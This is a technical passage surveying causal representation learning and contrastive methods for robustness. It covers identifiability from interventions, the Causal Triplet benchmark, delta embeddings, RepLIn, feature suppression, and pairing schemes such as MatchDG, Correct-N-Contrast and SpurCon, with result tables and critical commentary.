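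A classifier now learns to separate intervened photographs from ordinary ones, given equal numbers of each. Its ideal score is the log-odds, $\log p_{\text{int}}(x) - \log p_{\text{obs}}(x)$. The contribution of the mixing function cancels, as in time-contrastive learning. The density of the latents is a product with one term for each variable given its causes, and the intervention changes only the term for $z_t$. All the other terms cancel too, which leaves

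$$\log\frac{\sigma_t}{\tilde\sigma_t}-\frac{(z_t-\mu_t)^2}{2\tilde\sigma_t^2}+\frac{\big(z_t-\sum_j a_{tj}z_j\big)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

Each squared expression is linear in the latents, so the log-odds are quadratic in them. The last square contains only the target and its direct causes, which makes it possible to read the causal graph from a trained classifier.

### Soil moisture and grass height

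Let $z_1$ be soil moisture and $z_2$ grass height, in units that make the numbers simple:

$$z_1 := \epsilon_1,\qquad z_2 := z_1+\epsilon_2$$

Farmers who mow without regard to moisture replace the second equation with $z_2 := -1+\epsilon_2$. The log-odds that a photograph shows a mown field are then

$$-\tfrac12(z_2+1)^2+\tfrac12(z_2-z_1)^2$$

| Field | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Log-odds | Probability that it was mown |
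|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet soil, tall grass | 1 | 1 | −2 | 12% |
| Wet soil, short grass | 1 | −1 | 2 | 88% |
| Dry soil, short grass | −1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |

Short grass is strong evidence of mowing only where the soil is wet, because grass on dry soil would be short anyway. The network therefore has to represent both moisture and height to classify well.

Irrigation replaces the first equation with $z_1 := 1+\epsilon_1$. The log-odds for irrigation are $-\tfrac12(z_1-1)^2+\tfrac12 z_1^2$, which simplifies to $z_1-\tfrac12$. Grass height doesn't appear because height adds no further evidence of irrigation once the moisture is known.

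The graph follows from the last square in each formula. For mowing it is $(z_2-z_1)^2$, with weights of −1 on moisture and 1 on height. For irrigation it is $z_1^2$, with weights of 1 and 0. Stacking the weights gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The −1 below the diagonal represents an arrow from moisture to grass height with a coefficient of 1. The 0 above the diagonal means there is no arrow in the other direction.

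### Training the network

With real photographs, the latents and the weights are both unknown. Buchholz and colleagues learn them together by giving the classifier for intervention $i$ a final layer of the right shape:

$$\text{score}_i(x)=\alpha_i-\beta_i f_i(x)^2+\gamma_i f_i(x)+\big(w_i^\top f(x)\big)^2$$

All the classifiers share the encoder $f$, and $f_i$ is its $i$-th coordinate. The vectors $w_i$ are the rows of $W$. The numbering is arbitrary, because the experiments use exactly one intervention for each latent variable.

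The main part of the loss is the cross-entropy for separating each intervened dataset from the ordinary one. This term is contrastive in the same sense as time-contrastive learning, with whole datasets in place of positive pairs. Two further terms penalise dense graphs and cycles. If $a$ and $b$ are the two off-diagonal weights in a two-variable graph, the cycle penalty is $2\cosh(ab)-2$, which is zero only when at least one arrow is missing.

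### What the interventions identify

A distorted encoder might produce the same scores with different weights, so the shape of the final layer doesn't by itself guarantee recovery. To rule this out, the proof first shows that if two models of this kind generate the same datasets, a linear map connects their latents. This step relies on the quadratic part of the log-odds needing at most two squares, and only one if the target has no causes. That difference identifies the variables without causes, and the argument works through the graph from there. An earlier theorem by Squires and colleagues, for linear mixing functions, then removes the remaining linear ambiguity.

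With a perfect intervention on every latent variable, the data determine the latents up to order and scale, which is the strictest grade of identifiability. They also determine the causal graph, the target of each intervention and the size of each shift in the mean, measured in units of the noise. For $d$ latent variables this takes $d$ interventions, and no smaller number is enough in general. Buchholz and colleagues also examined what happens when other assumptions fail:

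| Change to the assumptions | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Interventions weaken or alter the links to the causes but don't cut them | Only the order of causes and effects is guaranteed, not the full graph or the latents |
| Interventions change only the mean or variance of the noise | Any causal graph can fit the data |
| Interventions fix the target at a constant | Recovery can fail even up to a linear map |
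| The noise is uniform instead of Gaussian | Linked and unlinked variables can produce the same data |

The condition in the second row is easy to violate by accident. A mower that removes the same five centimetres from every field leaves the effect of moisture on height intact. The photographs could then equally well come from two unrelated variables, moisture and the part of height that moisture doesn't explain. A mower that cuts every field to exactly the same height causes the problem in the third row. All the mown fields lie on a single line in the latent space, so they can't reveal the encoder's distortions away from that line.

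### Results on simulated data

Buchholz and colleagues tested the method on random causal graphs, with a random neural network as the mixing function, and on rendered images of balls whose coordinates were the latent variables. For comparison, they trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. In the table, a missing or extra arrow counts as one graph error and a reversed arrow as two.

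| Data | Latent variables | MCC, contrastive | MCC, VAE | Graph errors, contrastive | Errors of an empty graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 observed dimensions | 5 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| 100 observed dimensions | 5 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 observed dimensions | 10 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 3.6 | 18.6 |
| 100 observed dimensions | 10 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 18.6 |
| Images of 5 balls | 10 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 2.0 | 18.6 |
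| Images of 10 balls | 20 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 11.0 | 37.2 |

The method recovered the latents well, although it later failed on real images. The graph results make the method look somewhat better than it is. Five variables have only ten possible links, and the researchers set the expected number at ten, so every pair was linked and the method only had to find the directions. They also used this expected number to decide how many of the learned weights to count as links.

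In many simulated causal models, effects vary more than their causes, which can reveal the causal order of the variables. To check for this, the researchers rescaled the latents to equal variance. With ten latents and 20 observed dimensions, MCC fell only from 0.93 to 0.90, but graph errors rose from 3.6 to 9.6. In the other three settings without images, graph errors rose by at most 1.2.

Training also needs interventions that shift the mean, even though the theorem doesn't require them. If an intervention on a single variable changes only its variance, the log-odds depend on $z^2$, so $z$ and $-z$ get the same score. In theory, requiring the encoder to be smooth over the whole dataset resolves the sign, but in practice the encoder learned the absolute value $|z|$, which has no linear correlation with $z$ when the distribution is symmetric. In one experiment without mean shifts, the MCC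 was only 0.05.

Non-Gaussian noise reduced performance less. MCC stayed between 0.89 and 0.96 with four other noise distributions, including uniform noise, which is a potential problem in theory. Graph errors increased from 1.8 to between 3.0 and 3.8.

These experiments support the claims of recovery and causality, but not the claim of robustness, because Buchholz and colleagues didn't train a predictor on the recovered variables and test it under distribution shift.

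### Fewer, softer and overlapping interventions

Perfect interventions on every latent variable are hard to perform when the experimenter can't observe those variables. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists later results that allow soft interventions, latent models without a fixed parametric form, or interventions on several unknown variables at once. Most of these results relax one assumption by adding a restriction elsewhere.

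*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) reduces the number of interventions needed by allowing each experiment to change several unknown variables. For any two variables, some experiment must change the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. The number of experiments needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. For example, ten experiments are enough for 252 variables if each variable is changed in a different set of five experiments. Single-variable interventions would require 252 experiments.

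In exchange, the method requires a linear mixing function and data in which each variable's noise has been rescaled by a different factor. Lee and colleagues also bound the error of their estimates for a finite sample, which few results in this field do. Their estimator compares covariance matrices between environments and isn't contrastive.

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) keeps the mixing function general and relaxes the assumptions about interventions instead. Its April 2026 revision allows soft interventions on any number of unknown variables and still recovers the full causal graph. Each variable must equal a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, or noise whose variance also depends on the causes.

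Their proof begins with variables that affect no others, such as grass height in the pasture example. With constant noise variance, the log-density is a parabola in grass height, so its curvature is the same everywhere. Its curvature in moisture usually varies, provided that moisture affects height nonlinearly. The variable that comes last can therefore be identified from third derivatives. The method then fixes that variable's links and repeats the search among the rest.

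This argument fails if every mechanism is linear in every environment, so the theorem doesn't cover the model of Buchholz and colleagues. The theorem also needs many more environments, at least eight for two linked variables, compared with one ordinary dataset and two interventions. It guarantees less about the latents too, because a recovered variable may be mixed with any direct cause that also directly causes all of its effects. In the pasture example, the moisture coordinate would be unmixed, but the height coordinate could still contain moisture.

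Ng and colleagues estimate the model with a VAE and not with a contrastive loss. Their main simulations have only three latent variables.

### One scene before and after an action

A robot or a head-mounted camera can often record the same scene before and after an action, which gives a much closer comparison than two separate datasets. Many theories of paired data assume that everything except the target of the action stays exactly the same, but in real recordings the camera moves and hands block the view.

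*Causal Triplet* (Liu, Alahi and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built around such pairs. A model receives images from before and after an action and has to identify the action, such as opening, closing or cleaning. The simulated part has 100,000 image pairs from 10,000 indoor environments, with seven types of action and 24 types of object. The real part has 2,632 pairs from videos of people in kitchens.

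The benchmark tests two kinds of distribution shift. Under a compositional shift, the objects and actions are familiar but their combinations are new. For example, a model might train on opening doors and closing drawers, then have to recognise a drawer being opened. Under a systematic shift, the test objects belong to classes that never appeared in training.

Liu and colleagues first trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on pairs of simulated images of single objects. The network joined the features of the two images end to end and classified the action from the result. Its accuracy was 96% on familiar combinations of action and object but 36% on new ones. The object's class could also be predicted from the action representation with about 87% accuracy, so the network had probably learned shortcuts such as "if it is a door, it is being opened".

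They then added causal knowledge to the training in two ways. Penalising information about the object's class raised accuracy on new combinations to 41%. Penalising changes in parts of the representation that the action shouldn't affect raised it to 47%. On new object classes, the two penalties raised accuracy from 48% to 50% and 54% respectively. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 13 to 18 points on new combinations, so the ranking of the methods there is uncertain. Both penalties also require extra labels. The first uses the class of every object, and the second uses the part of the representation that each action should change.

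Scenes with several objects allowed a more direct test of how much the right structure would help. The simulator supplied an "oracle" mask showing which object had changed. The comparison was with Slot Attention, an unsupervised method for dividing a scene into objects.

| Method | Familiar object classes | New object classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 30% |
| ResNet-18 with the oracle mask | 90% | 42% |
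| Slot Attention, features averaged over objects | 49% | 15% |
| Slot Attention, objects matched between images | 66% | 21% |

The oracle mask added 12 points on new classes, so knowing the structure helps, but a gap of 48 points between familiar and new classes remained even with the mask. The mask shows where the change happened, but it doesn't provide a representation of an unfamiliar object's state.

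Slot Attention didn't find the structure well enough to be useful. Matching objects between images gave higher accuracy than averaging over them, but it was still nine points below the plain ResNet's accuracy and half that achieved with the oracle mask. Slot Attention's scene reconstructions were also blurry. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Liu and colleagues froze the Slot Attention encoder but fine-tuned the ResNet.

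On the kitchen videos, where all the encoders were frozen, ResNet-18 scored 17% on new object classes. GroupViT, a network that groups image regions and was pretrained on internet data, scored 27% when the researchers matched the groups between images and 24% when they averaged them. CLIP also scored 24%. Most of the improvement over ResNet-18 therefore came with a different pretrained network, and about three points came from matching the groups.

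### Subtracting one image from the other

Alimisis and Diou (2025), in *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, obtained much better results on this benchmark by representing the action instead of the scene. They encode both images and subtract:

$$\delta = f(\tilde x)-f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image before the action and $\tilde x$ the image after it. The classifier's only input is $\delta$, which the paper calls a Causal Delta Embedding if it is sparse, unaffected by irrelevant parts of the scene and the same for every object.

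An encoder might have one coordinate for the type of object and another for how far open it is. Opening a door would change the output from (3, 0) to (3, 1), and opening a drawer would change it from (5, 0) to (5, 1). The difference is (0, 1) in both cases. A classifier that received all four numbers instead of the difference could still use the 3 or the 5 as a shortcut.

Training minimises a sum of three terms:

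$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{action}}+2\,\mathcal L_{\text{contrast}}+\mathcal L_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first is the cross-entropy for naming the action, and the third is the average sum of the absolute values in $\delta$. Only the middle term is contrastive:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{contrast}}=-\sum_i\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(\delta_i,\delta_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{j\neq i}e^{\mathrm{sim}(\delta_i,\delta_j)/\tau}}$$

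$P(i)$ contains the other examples in the batch with the same action label, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. Opening a door and opening a drawer form a positive pair, while opening and closing the same door form a negative pair. The action is therefore content and the object is style. The method is supervised because it needs action labels.

For scenes with several objects, the model computes a difference for each patch of the image and trains on the patches that change most. The table compares accuracy under shift with the results of Liu and colleagues. The ranges cover three pretrained networks.

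| Test | ResNet-18 | Best result of Liu and colleagues | Delta embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object, new combinations | 36% | 47% | 91–95% |
| One object, new classes | 48% | 54% | 71–75% |
| Several objects, new classes | 30% | 42%, with the oracle mask | 30–48% |
| Real kitchens, new classes | 17% | 27% | 30–34% |

The improvement on single objects is convincing because better pretraining can't explain it. When Alimisis and Diou trained one of the same pretrained networks without delta embeddings, it scored only 34% on new combinations and 47% on new classes.

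The evidence from complex scenes is weaker. Results there ranged from 30%, no better than ResNet-18, to 48%, depending on the pretrained network. In the kitchen test, delta embeddings with CLIP scored 34%, compared with 24% for CLIP in the original benchmark. But Alimisis and Diou also updated the encoder during training, whereas Liu and colleagues had frozen it.

An ablation on single objects from new classes shows how much each part of the method contributed:

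| Version | Accuracy on new classes |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75% |
| Without the sparsity term | 73% |
| Without the contrastive term | 68% |
| Subtraction with the action loss only | 67% |
| The same pretrained network without delta embeddings | 47% |

Subtraction accounts for 20 of the 28 points gained. The contrastive term adds about seven points, so it helps but is not the main reason for the robustness.

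Alimisis and Diou also report that opposite actions, such as opening and closing, have representations that point in exactly opposite directions. Much of this follows from the arithmetic, although they present it as structure that the model learned by itself. Swapping the two images reverses the sign of $\delta$, so if closing a door looks like opening it in reverse, the two representations have to be opposites.

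The method assumes that an action has roughly the same effect on every object, which Alimisis and Diou acknowledge as a limitation. Opening a door, for example, may look little like opening a bottle. They measured accuracy, not recovery of the latent factors, so their results support the robustness claim but don't show that the encoder found the causal variables.

### Enforcing the independence that an intervention creates

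Buchholz and colleagues try to discover the causal graph, whereas Sreekumar and Boddeti's method, RepLIn, assumes that the relevant part is already known and uses it to make a predictor more robust. When a hard intervention sets a variable, that variable becomes independent of its causes. RepLIn requires the learned representations of the variable and its causes to be independent as well.

In the windmill data, where the intervention makes the distance $B$ independent of the blade $A$, RepLIn learns one representation for each factor, $F_A$ and $F_B$, and minimises

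$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda_{\text{dep}}\,\mathrm{NHSIC}\big(F_A^{\text{int}},F_B^{\text{int}}\big)+\lambda_{\text{self}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{self}}$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. NHSIC is a kernel-based measure of statistical dependence, and RepLIn applies it only to the interventional samples, since $A$ and $B$ are dependent in the other samples. Useless representations could also be independent of each other, so the last term rewards dependence between each representation and its own label. This objective is not contrastive, because it doesn't compare related pairs with unrelated ones or train a classifier to tell the datasets apart.

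Sreekumar and Boddeti prove that, in a linear version of the problem, ordinary training gives some weight to the signal from $B$ when predicting $A$, unless every training sample is interventional. This happens because the direct signal from $A$ is noisy and $B$ provides additional evidence in the observational data. With enough interventional data, a penalty on linear dependence makes the robust solution the better one.

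The table shows accuracy in predicting $A$ under intervention on the windmill data, averaged over five runs. "Equal weight" means training gave the interventional and ordinary samples the same total weight. The third row gives the highest score in each column among six methods designed to generalise across domains.

| Method | 50% interventional | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.9% | 62.8% | 59.5% | 60.2% |
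| Ordinary training, equal weight | 73.7% | 73.6% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Best of six other methods | 80.1% | 80.4% | 79.9% | 73.9% |
| RepLIn | 87.9% | 83.2% | 73.6% | 67.5% |
| RepLIn, equal weight | 88.5% | 87.9% | 86.4% | 78.4% |

With equal weighting, RepLIn was the most accurate method at every share of interventional data. Without it, RepLIn fell behind several competitors once the share dropped to 5%. The reported drops between ordinary and interventional accuracy imply that the equally weighted version still scored about 95% on ordinary data, so the gain in robustness came with little loss of accuracy there.

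RepLIn's advantage was less dependable with more variables. One test used a graph of five binary factors and measured how accurately each method predicted one of the root causes during an intervention on one of its effects. When half of the data were interventional, RepLIn scored 95.4% and equally weighted ordinary training scored 79.7%. When only 10% were interventional, RepLIn scored 72.2% and ordinary training scored 74.0%.

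Sreekumar and Boddeti also tested photographs of faces, which they sampled so that smiling influenced the gender of the person shown. Under intervention, RepLIn's relative loss of accuracy in recognising smiles was 4 to 7 percentage points smaller than that of equally weighted ordinary training. It also lost less accuracy in a test on toxic online comments. They created the causal link in both datasets by choosing which examples to include, so the tests use real images and text but not naturally occurring shifts.

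Among the many windmill networks tested, all those that lost a lot of accuracy under intervention had strong dependence between their two representations, but some networks with strong dependence lost little accuracy. Robustness therefore does not require independence, although enforcing independence often helps.

To use RepLIn, an engineer has to know which samples are interventional, which variable the intervention changed, and what that variable's direct causes are. The engineer also needs labels for the changed variable and its direct causes. If the engineer mistakes a direct cause for an effect, training leaves out the corresponding independence constraint.

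## Stopping an easy or spurious feature from dominating

An encoder can fail to learn a feature even though both views of every pair share it, a problem called feature suppression. Two crops of the cow photograph may contain the same cow and the same grass, but InfoNCE only requires the encoder to match each crop to its partner in a batch. If no other photograph in the batch has the same grass, the encoder can find the partner from the grass alone and gains little from the harder task of learning the cow's shape. This differs from losing factors that the augmentations vary strongly, because here the augmentations leave the lost feature intact.

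Suppression can damage robustness because the encoder may drop a feature that would have stayed reliable, and the feature it keeps may be spurious.

### A few bits are enough

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, demonstrated the problem by adding channels to each image, alongside red, green and blue, that encoded a random number in binary, with the same bits at every pixel. Augmentation altered the colours but not the bits, so both views of an image carried the same number. Adding fewer than 15 bits to CIFAR10 images was enough to make the encoder ignore the colour channels completely.

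Fifteen random bits allow 32,768 different codes. In a batch of 512 images, the chance that some other image shares a given image's code is about 1.6%, so the code almost always identifies the partner. A larger batch would contain more shared codes and make other features useful again, but the batch has to double for every extra bit. Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images. Other contrastive losses didn't solve the problem, and in preliminary tests BYOL, which uses no negatives, had it too. A VAE was affected much less, since it has to reconstruct the whole image.

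Size can also make a feature easy to learn. The same researchers put two handwritten digits on one canvas, kept the first at 20 × 20 pixels and enlarged the second. They trained encoders with SimCLR, then used a linear head to classify each digit from the frozen representation. The table gives the accuracy for the small digit.

| Training | Second digit 20 × 20 | 40 × 40 | 60 × 60 | 80 × 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
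| Supervised | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| None (random weights) | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, a large digit beside a small one reduced accuracy on the small digit almost to the level of an untrained network. Accuracy on the larger digit never fell below 97.7%.

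A third experiment used ImageNet photographs overlaid with copies of a digit. As the number of distinct digits in the training set grew, the encoder represented digits better and accuracy on the ImageNet classes fell sharply. Supervised accuracy on the same pictures hardly changed, so the objects were still recognisable.

Chen and colleagues concede that these datasets are not fully realistic. But ordinary photographs have a similar shortcut, because two crops of one picture usually share a distribution of colours. Without colour distortion, a model can match the crops by colour instead of by the object's class, and the representation it learns is much worse. Many other shortcuts have no equally simple transformation to counter them.

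### Lower loss, worse features

Better optimisation would not necessarily help, because an encoder can minimise InfoNCE perfectly while suppressing a feature. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* for features, such as colour and shape, that are independent and each uniformly distributed over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output. With infinitely many negatives, the loss is lowest when partners have the same output and the outputs spread evenly over the sphere. An encoder can achieve both by outputting only the colour or only the shape.

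The theorem on content and style guarantees that the encoder recovers the whole content block, but it gives the encoder one output dimension for each content factor. The result from Robinson and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because the output in their proof has room for only one feature. In practice, too few output dimensions can't fully explain why encoders ignore features, since the CIFAR10 encoders that ignored the colour channels had 64. This suggests that the limited batch size also plays a part.

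Robinson and colleagues also compared the loss with the quality of the features. They trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture, and seven on photographs of objects overlaid with digits. Encoders with a lower loss were better at colour and digits but worse at shape, texture and objects.

The encoders differed in training temperature and in the difficulty of their negatives, but the researchers computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5. This favours encoders trained near that value and may explain part of this pattern. Even so, an engineer who selects the encoder with the lowest loss could easily choose one that has ignored the object.

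### Temperature and hard negatives

Temperature and the choice of negatives both affect which feature dominates. A lower temperature gives more weight to the negatives most similar to the anchor. If an encoder relies mostly on colour, these are images of the same colour as the anchor, so the encoder has to learn shape or texture to distinguish them from it. Hard negative mining has the same effect because it selects more of these images as negatives.

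The experiments by Robinson and colleagues followed this pattern. The encoder represented colour well and shape and texture badly when the temperature was high or the negatives were easy, and it did the opposite when the temperature was low or the negatives were hard. The small digit in the previous table also remained in the representation longer at the lower temperature.

With these settings, the model learns one feature at the expense of another. In the extreme case where every candidate in the batch has the same colour, Robinson and colleagues prove that every minimiser of the loss suppresses colour. An engineer who considers colour spurious can use this effect to remove it, but the effect is harmful if the task needs colour.

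Implicit feature modification is a proposed method for the engineer who wants both features. It subtracts a small amount $\varepsilon$ from the similarity of the true partner and adds $\varepsilon$ to the similarity of each negative. This is the worst change an adversary could make by moving each output a distance $\varepsilon$. In the earlier example with similarities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 and −0.2, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 changes them to 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, and the loss at a temperature of 0.5 rises from 0.39 to 0.54. The encoder has to find further differences to lower it again. Training minimises the average of the ordinary and the modified loss.

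The method improved the readout of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains were smaller on real images. Accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 81.1%, and on lung scans the $R^2$ for one measure of breathing capacity rose from 0.57 to 0.62. None of these tests involved a distribution shift, and an encoder that keeps more features may keep more spurious ones.

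*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) notes that few methods address suppression specifically. One adds a reconstruction loss, in line with the VAE result, but it requires too much computation for models on the scale of CLIP.

### One batch, paired three ways

An engineer who knows which feature is spurious can choose training pairs that remove its advantage. For example, suppose an image of a cow on grass has another cow as its positive partner and three camels as negatives. One encoder represents only the background, giving a similarity of 1 when backgrounds match and 0 when they differ. A second represents only the animal and scores similarity the same way. A third represents both equally, so its similarity is the average of the other two. The table gives each encoder's InfoNCE loss at a temperature of 0.5.

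| Partner | Negatives | Background only | Both equally | Animal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Three camels on sand | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Cow on grass | Three camels on grass | 1.39 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Cow on sand | Three camels on grass | 3.14 | 1.39 | 0.34 |

The first row is a typical batch when cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. All three encoders have the same loss, so training does not favour the animal, and an encoder is likely to learn the easier feature. In the second row, every candidate has the same background, so an encoder that represents only the background does no better than chance. In the third row, the background points to the wrong candidates, so relying on it is worse than guessing.

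The remedies below build batches like those in the second or third row. They differ mainly in how they find the right images, which can be scarce. If only a few cows in the dataset stand on sand, the batches have to reuse the same few photographs as partners.

### Matching an object across domains

*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) pairs images from different domains. In its causal model, an underlying object, such as an individual cow, determines the causal features, which determine the label. The domain affects the other features. The representation should therefore be the same for all images of one object, whatever their domain.

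This condition differs from the anti-causal condition $f(X)\perp E\mid Y$, which compares whole classes across domains. Their counterexample shows that a feature can satisfy the anti-causal condition and still fail in a new domain. The label is positive when a stable quantity $c$ is above zero. The inputs are $x_1=c+\text{offset}$ and $x_2=\text{offset}$, where the offset is 1 in the first training domain and 2 in the second. Positive cases have $c$ between 1 and 3 in the first domain and between 0 and 2 in the second, so $x_1$ lies between 2 and 4 in both. For negative cases, $x_1$ lies between −1 and 1 in both. So $x_1$ satisfies the anti-causal condition, and a threshold of 1.5 classifies all the training data correctly. In a third domain, the offset is 0 and positive cases have $c$ between 0 and 2. Only a quarter of those cases exceed the threshold, and overall accuracy falls to 62.5%.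 The difference $x_1-x_2$ equals $c$, so it would have classified every domain correctly, although it violates the anti-causal condition.

Datasets rarely record which images show the same object, so the method, MatchDG, estimates the matches. It assumes that images of the same class are closer in their causal features than images of different classes. Training starts with random same-class pairs from different domains and uses images of other classes as negatives. The algorithm regularly replaces each image's partner with the nearest same-class image in the current representation. A second phase trains a classifier while penalising the distance between matched images. MatchDG needs class and domain labels, but no labels for the spurious feature. A hybrid version also treats each image and its augmented copy as a known match.

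The table shows accuracy on domains that were absent from training.

| Test | Plain training | MatchDG | Hybrid | True matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, five training angles | 93.0% | 95.1% | – | 96.0% |
| Rotated digits, two training angles | 59.7% | 69.7% | – | 80.4% |
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 81.7% | 83.2% | 84.4% | – |
| Chest X-rays, tested on RSNA | 55.1% | 58.2% | 64.3% | – |
| Chest X-rays, tested on CheXpert | 60.9% | 59.0% | 60.6% | – |
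| Chest X-rays, tested on NIH | 53.4% | 53.2% | 57.6% | – |

On the digits, where the true matches are known, better matching led to better accuracy. MatchDG found the correct match for 29% of images, compared with 16% for the representation from plain training.

Mahajan and colleagues built a shortcut into the X-ray test by shifting all the images without pneumonia downwards in the training data but not in the test data. MatchDG alone did slightly worse than plain training on two of the three test sets. Its assumption about distances may not hold here, since two patients with pneumonia can look less alike than a sick and a healthy patient of similar build.

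Mahajan and colleagues also prove that the causal features cannot be identified from their data, even when the objects are known. Their method is therefore meant to improve robustness, with no guarantee that it recovers those features.

### Pairing across the spurious feature

Correct-N-Contrast, which Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues introduced in 2022, does not need domain labels. It assumes that an ordinary classifier will rely on the spurious feature, so it uses the classifier's predictions as a proxy for that feature. If the classifier mistakes a cow for a camel, the photograph probably contains sand. The contrastive stage pulls together images of the same class with different predictions, and pushes apart images of different classes with the same prediction. These are the pairs in the third row of the small batch. The approach fails if the first classifier's errors have another cause, such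 as blurred images.

Many scans that show a collapsed lung also contain tubes or other support devices, and many photographs of skin lesions contain a ruler. Neither the device nor the ruler causes the disease, so a classifier should ignore them. In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing pairs of medical images by class and spurious feature alone is not enough, because two patients also differ in many other ways. Their method therefore looks for two images of the same patient.

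An expert first marks ten images for each combination of diagnosis and spurious feature, or 40 images when both are binary. A frozen pretrained encoder turns them into vectors, and the average of the vectors with a device becomes the prototype for "device". Every other training image receives the label of the nearest prototype. The method then trains a small network on the frozen vectors with the loss

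$$\mathcal L=\alpha_1\mathcal L_1+\alpha_2\mathcal L_2+\alpha_3\mathcal L_3$$

Each $\mathcal L_k$ has the same form as the contrastive term for delta embeddings, but uses a different set $P_k(i)$ of positive partners for image $i$. The set $P_1(i)$, with weight $\alpha_1=4$, contains images with the same patient and diagnosis as image $i$ but a different value of the spurious feature. The set $P_2(i)$, with weight 2, contains images that match image $i$ on all three. The set $P_3(i)$, with weight 1, contains images of other patients with the same diagnosis.

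The usual measure for such methods is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across all combinations of class and spurious feature. The table includes Waterbirds, a standard dataset in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. In this dataset, the species takes the place of the patient. "Contrastive adapters", a later method by Zhang and Ré, also aligns images of the same class across different values of the spurious feature.

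| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CheXpert (devices) | ISIC 2020 (rulers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 58.1% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Linear classifier, groups reweighted | 79.4% | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| Contrastive adapters | 77.7% | 50.8% | 24.6% |
| SpurCon | 87.1% | 73.0% | 65.0% |

The method in the second row uses the same estimated labels as SpurCon, but gives rare groups more weight instead of using contrastive training. On CheXpert, this reweighting accounts for about 35 of the 37 points by which SpurCon beats the plain classifier. The contrastive loss helps more on Waterbirds, where it adds nearly eight points.

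Average accuracy is misleading on the skin lesion data because more than 98% of the test images are benign. The plain classifier's average of 98.2% is what it would get by calling every image benign. SpurCon detects more cancers, but its average accuracy is lower, at 80.3%. The smallest test group has only 27 images, so the accuracy estimate for that group is imprecise. SpurCon's result also depends on the estimated labels. When Nadir and colleagues corrupted 20% of them, worst-group accuracy fell to 54.7%, below that of the reweighted classifier with uncorrupted labels.

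The clearest evidence that the pairing itself helps comes from an artificial dataset of shapes on striped or dotted backgrounds. With equal weights on the three sets of pairs, worst-group accuracy was 60.3%. Raising only the weight of pairs that differ in background increased it to 78.5%, and the full weighting increased it to 80.7%.

### Rebalancing batches without labels

Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, try to balance the batch without class labels or any labels for the spurious feature. They treat one view in each pair as an anchor $a$, and model the other view $x^+$ as a function of the anchor, a hidden spurious variable $s$ and noise. The relation between $a$ and $s$ can differ from batch to batch, but the mechanism that produces $x^+$ stays the same. The aim is a batch in which the two are independent:

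$$p(x^+,a,s)=p(x^+\mid a,s)\,p(a)\,p(s)$$

A model trained on such batches provably has the lowest worst-case loss over all relations between $a$ and $s$, if the anchor and the spurious variable can both be recovered from $x^+$ and the possible environments are diverse enough.

The algorithm first trains a type of VAE to estimate $s$. For each pair, it then calculates the probability of every anchor given that pair's value of $s$. This list of probabilities is a propensity score, which statisticians use to make treated and untreated patients comparable. To build a batch, the algorithm draws one pair at random and adds the pairs whose scores are closest to that pair's score. The spurious variable is then little help in matching anchors to their partners, as in the second row of the small batch.

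The method depends on the VAE's hidden variable $s$ being the spurious one, which Qiang and colleagues state they do not prove directly. Their identification result assumes a family of distributions for $s$ given the anchor. If $s$ captured the shape of the animal instead of the background, the batches would contain similar animals, and by the argument of Robinson and colleagues, training would then suppress features of the animal. A direct search for matching pairs also takes a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size.

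The reported gains are consistent. After 1,000 epochs on ImageNet, linear accuracy rose from 70.5% to 73.7% for SimCLR and from 75.3% to 77.4% for SwAV, a clustering-based method. In a test with five classes from miniImageNet and five labelled examples of each, SimCLR improved from 51.1% to 62.9%. This test measures generalisation to new classes, but not what happens when a known spurious correlation reverses. The main experiments do not measure worst-group accuracy, so they support the causal explanation less strongly than the claim that the batches produce better features.

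### Generating new backgrounds

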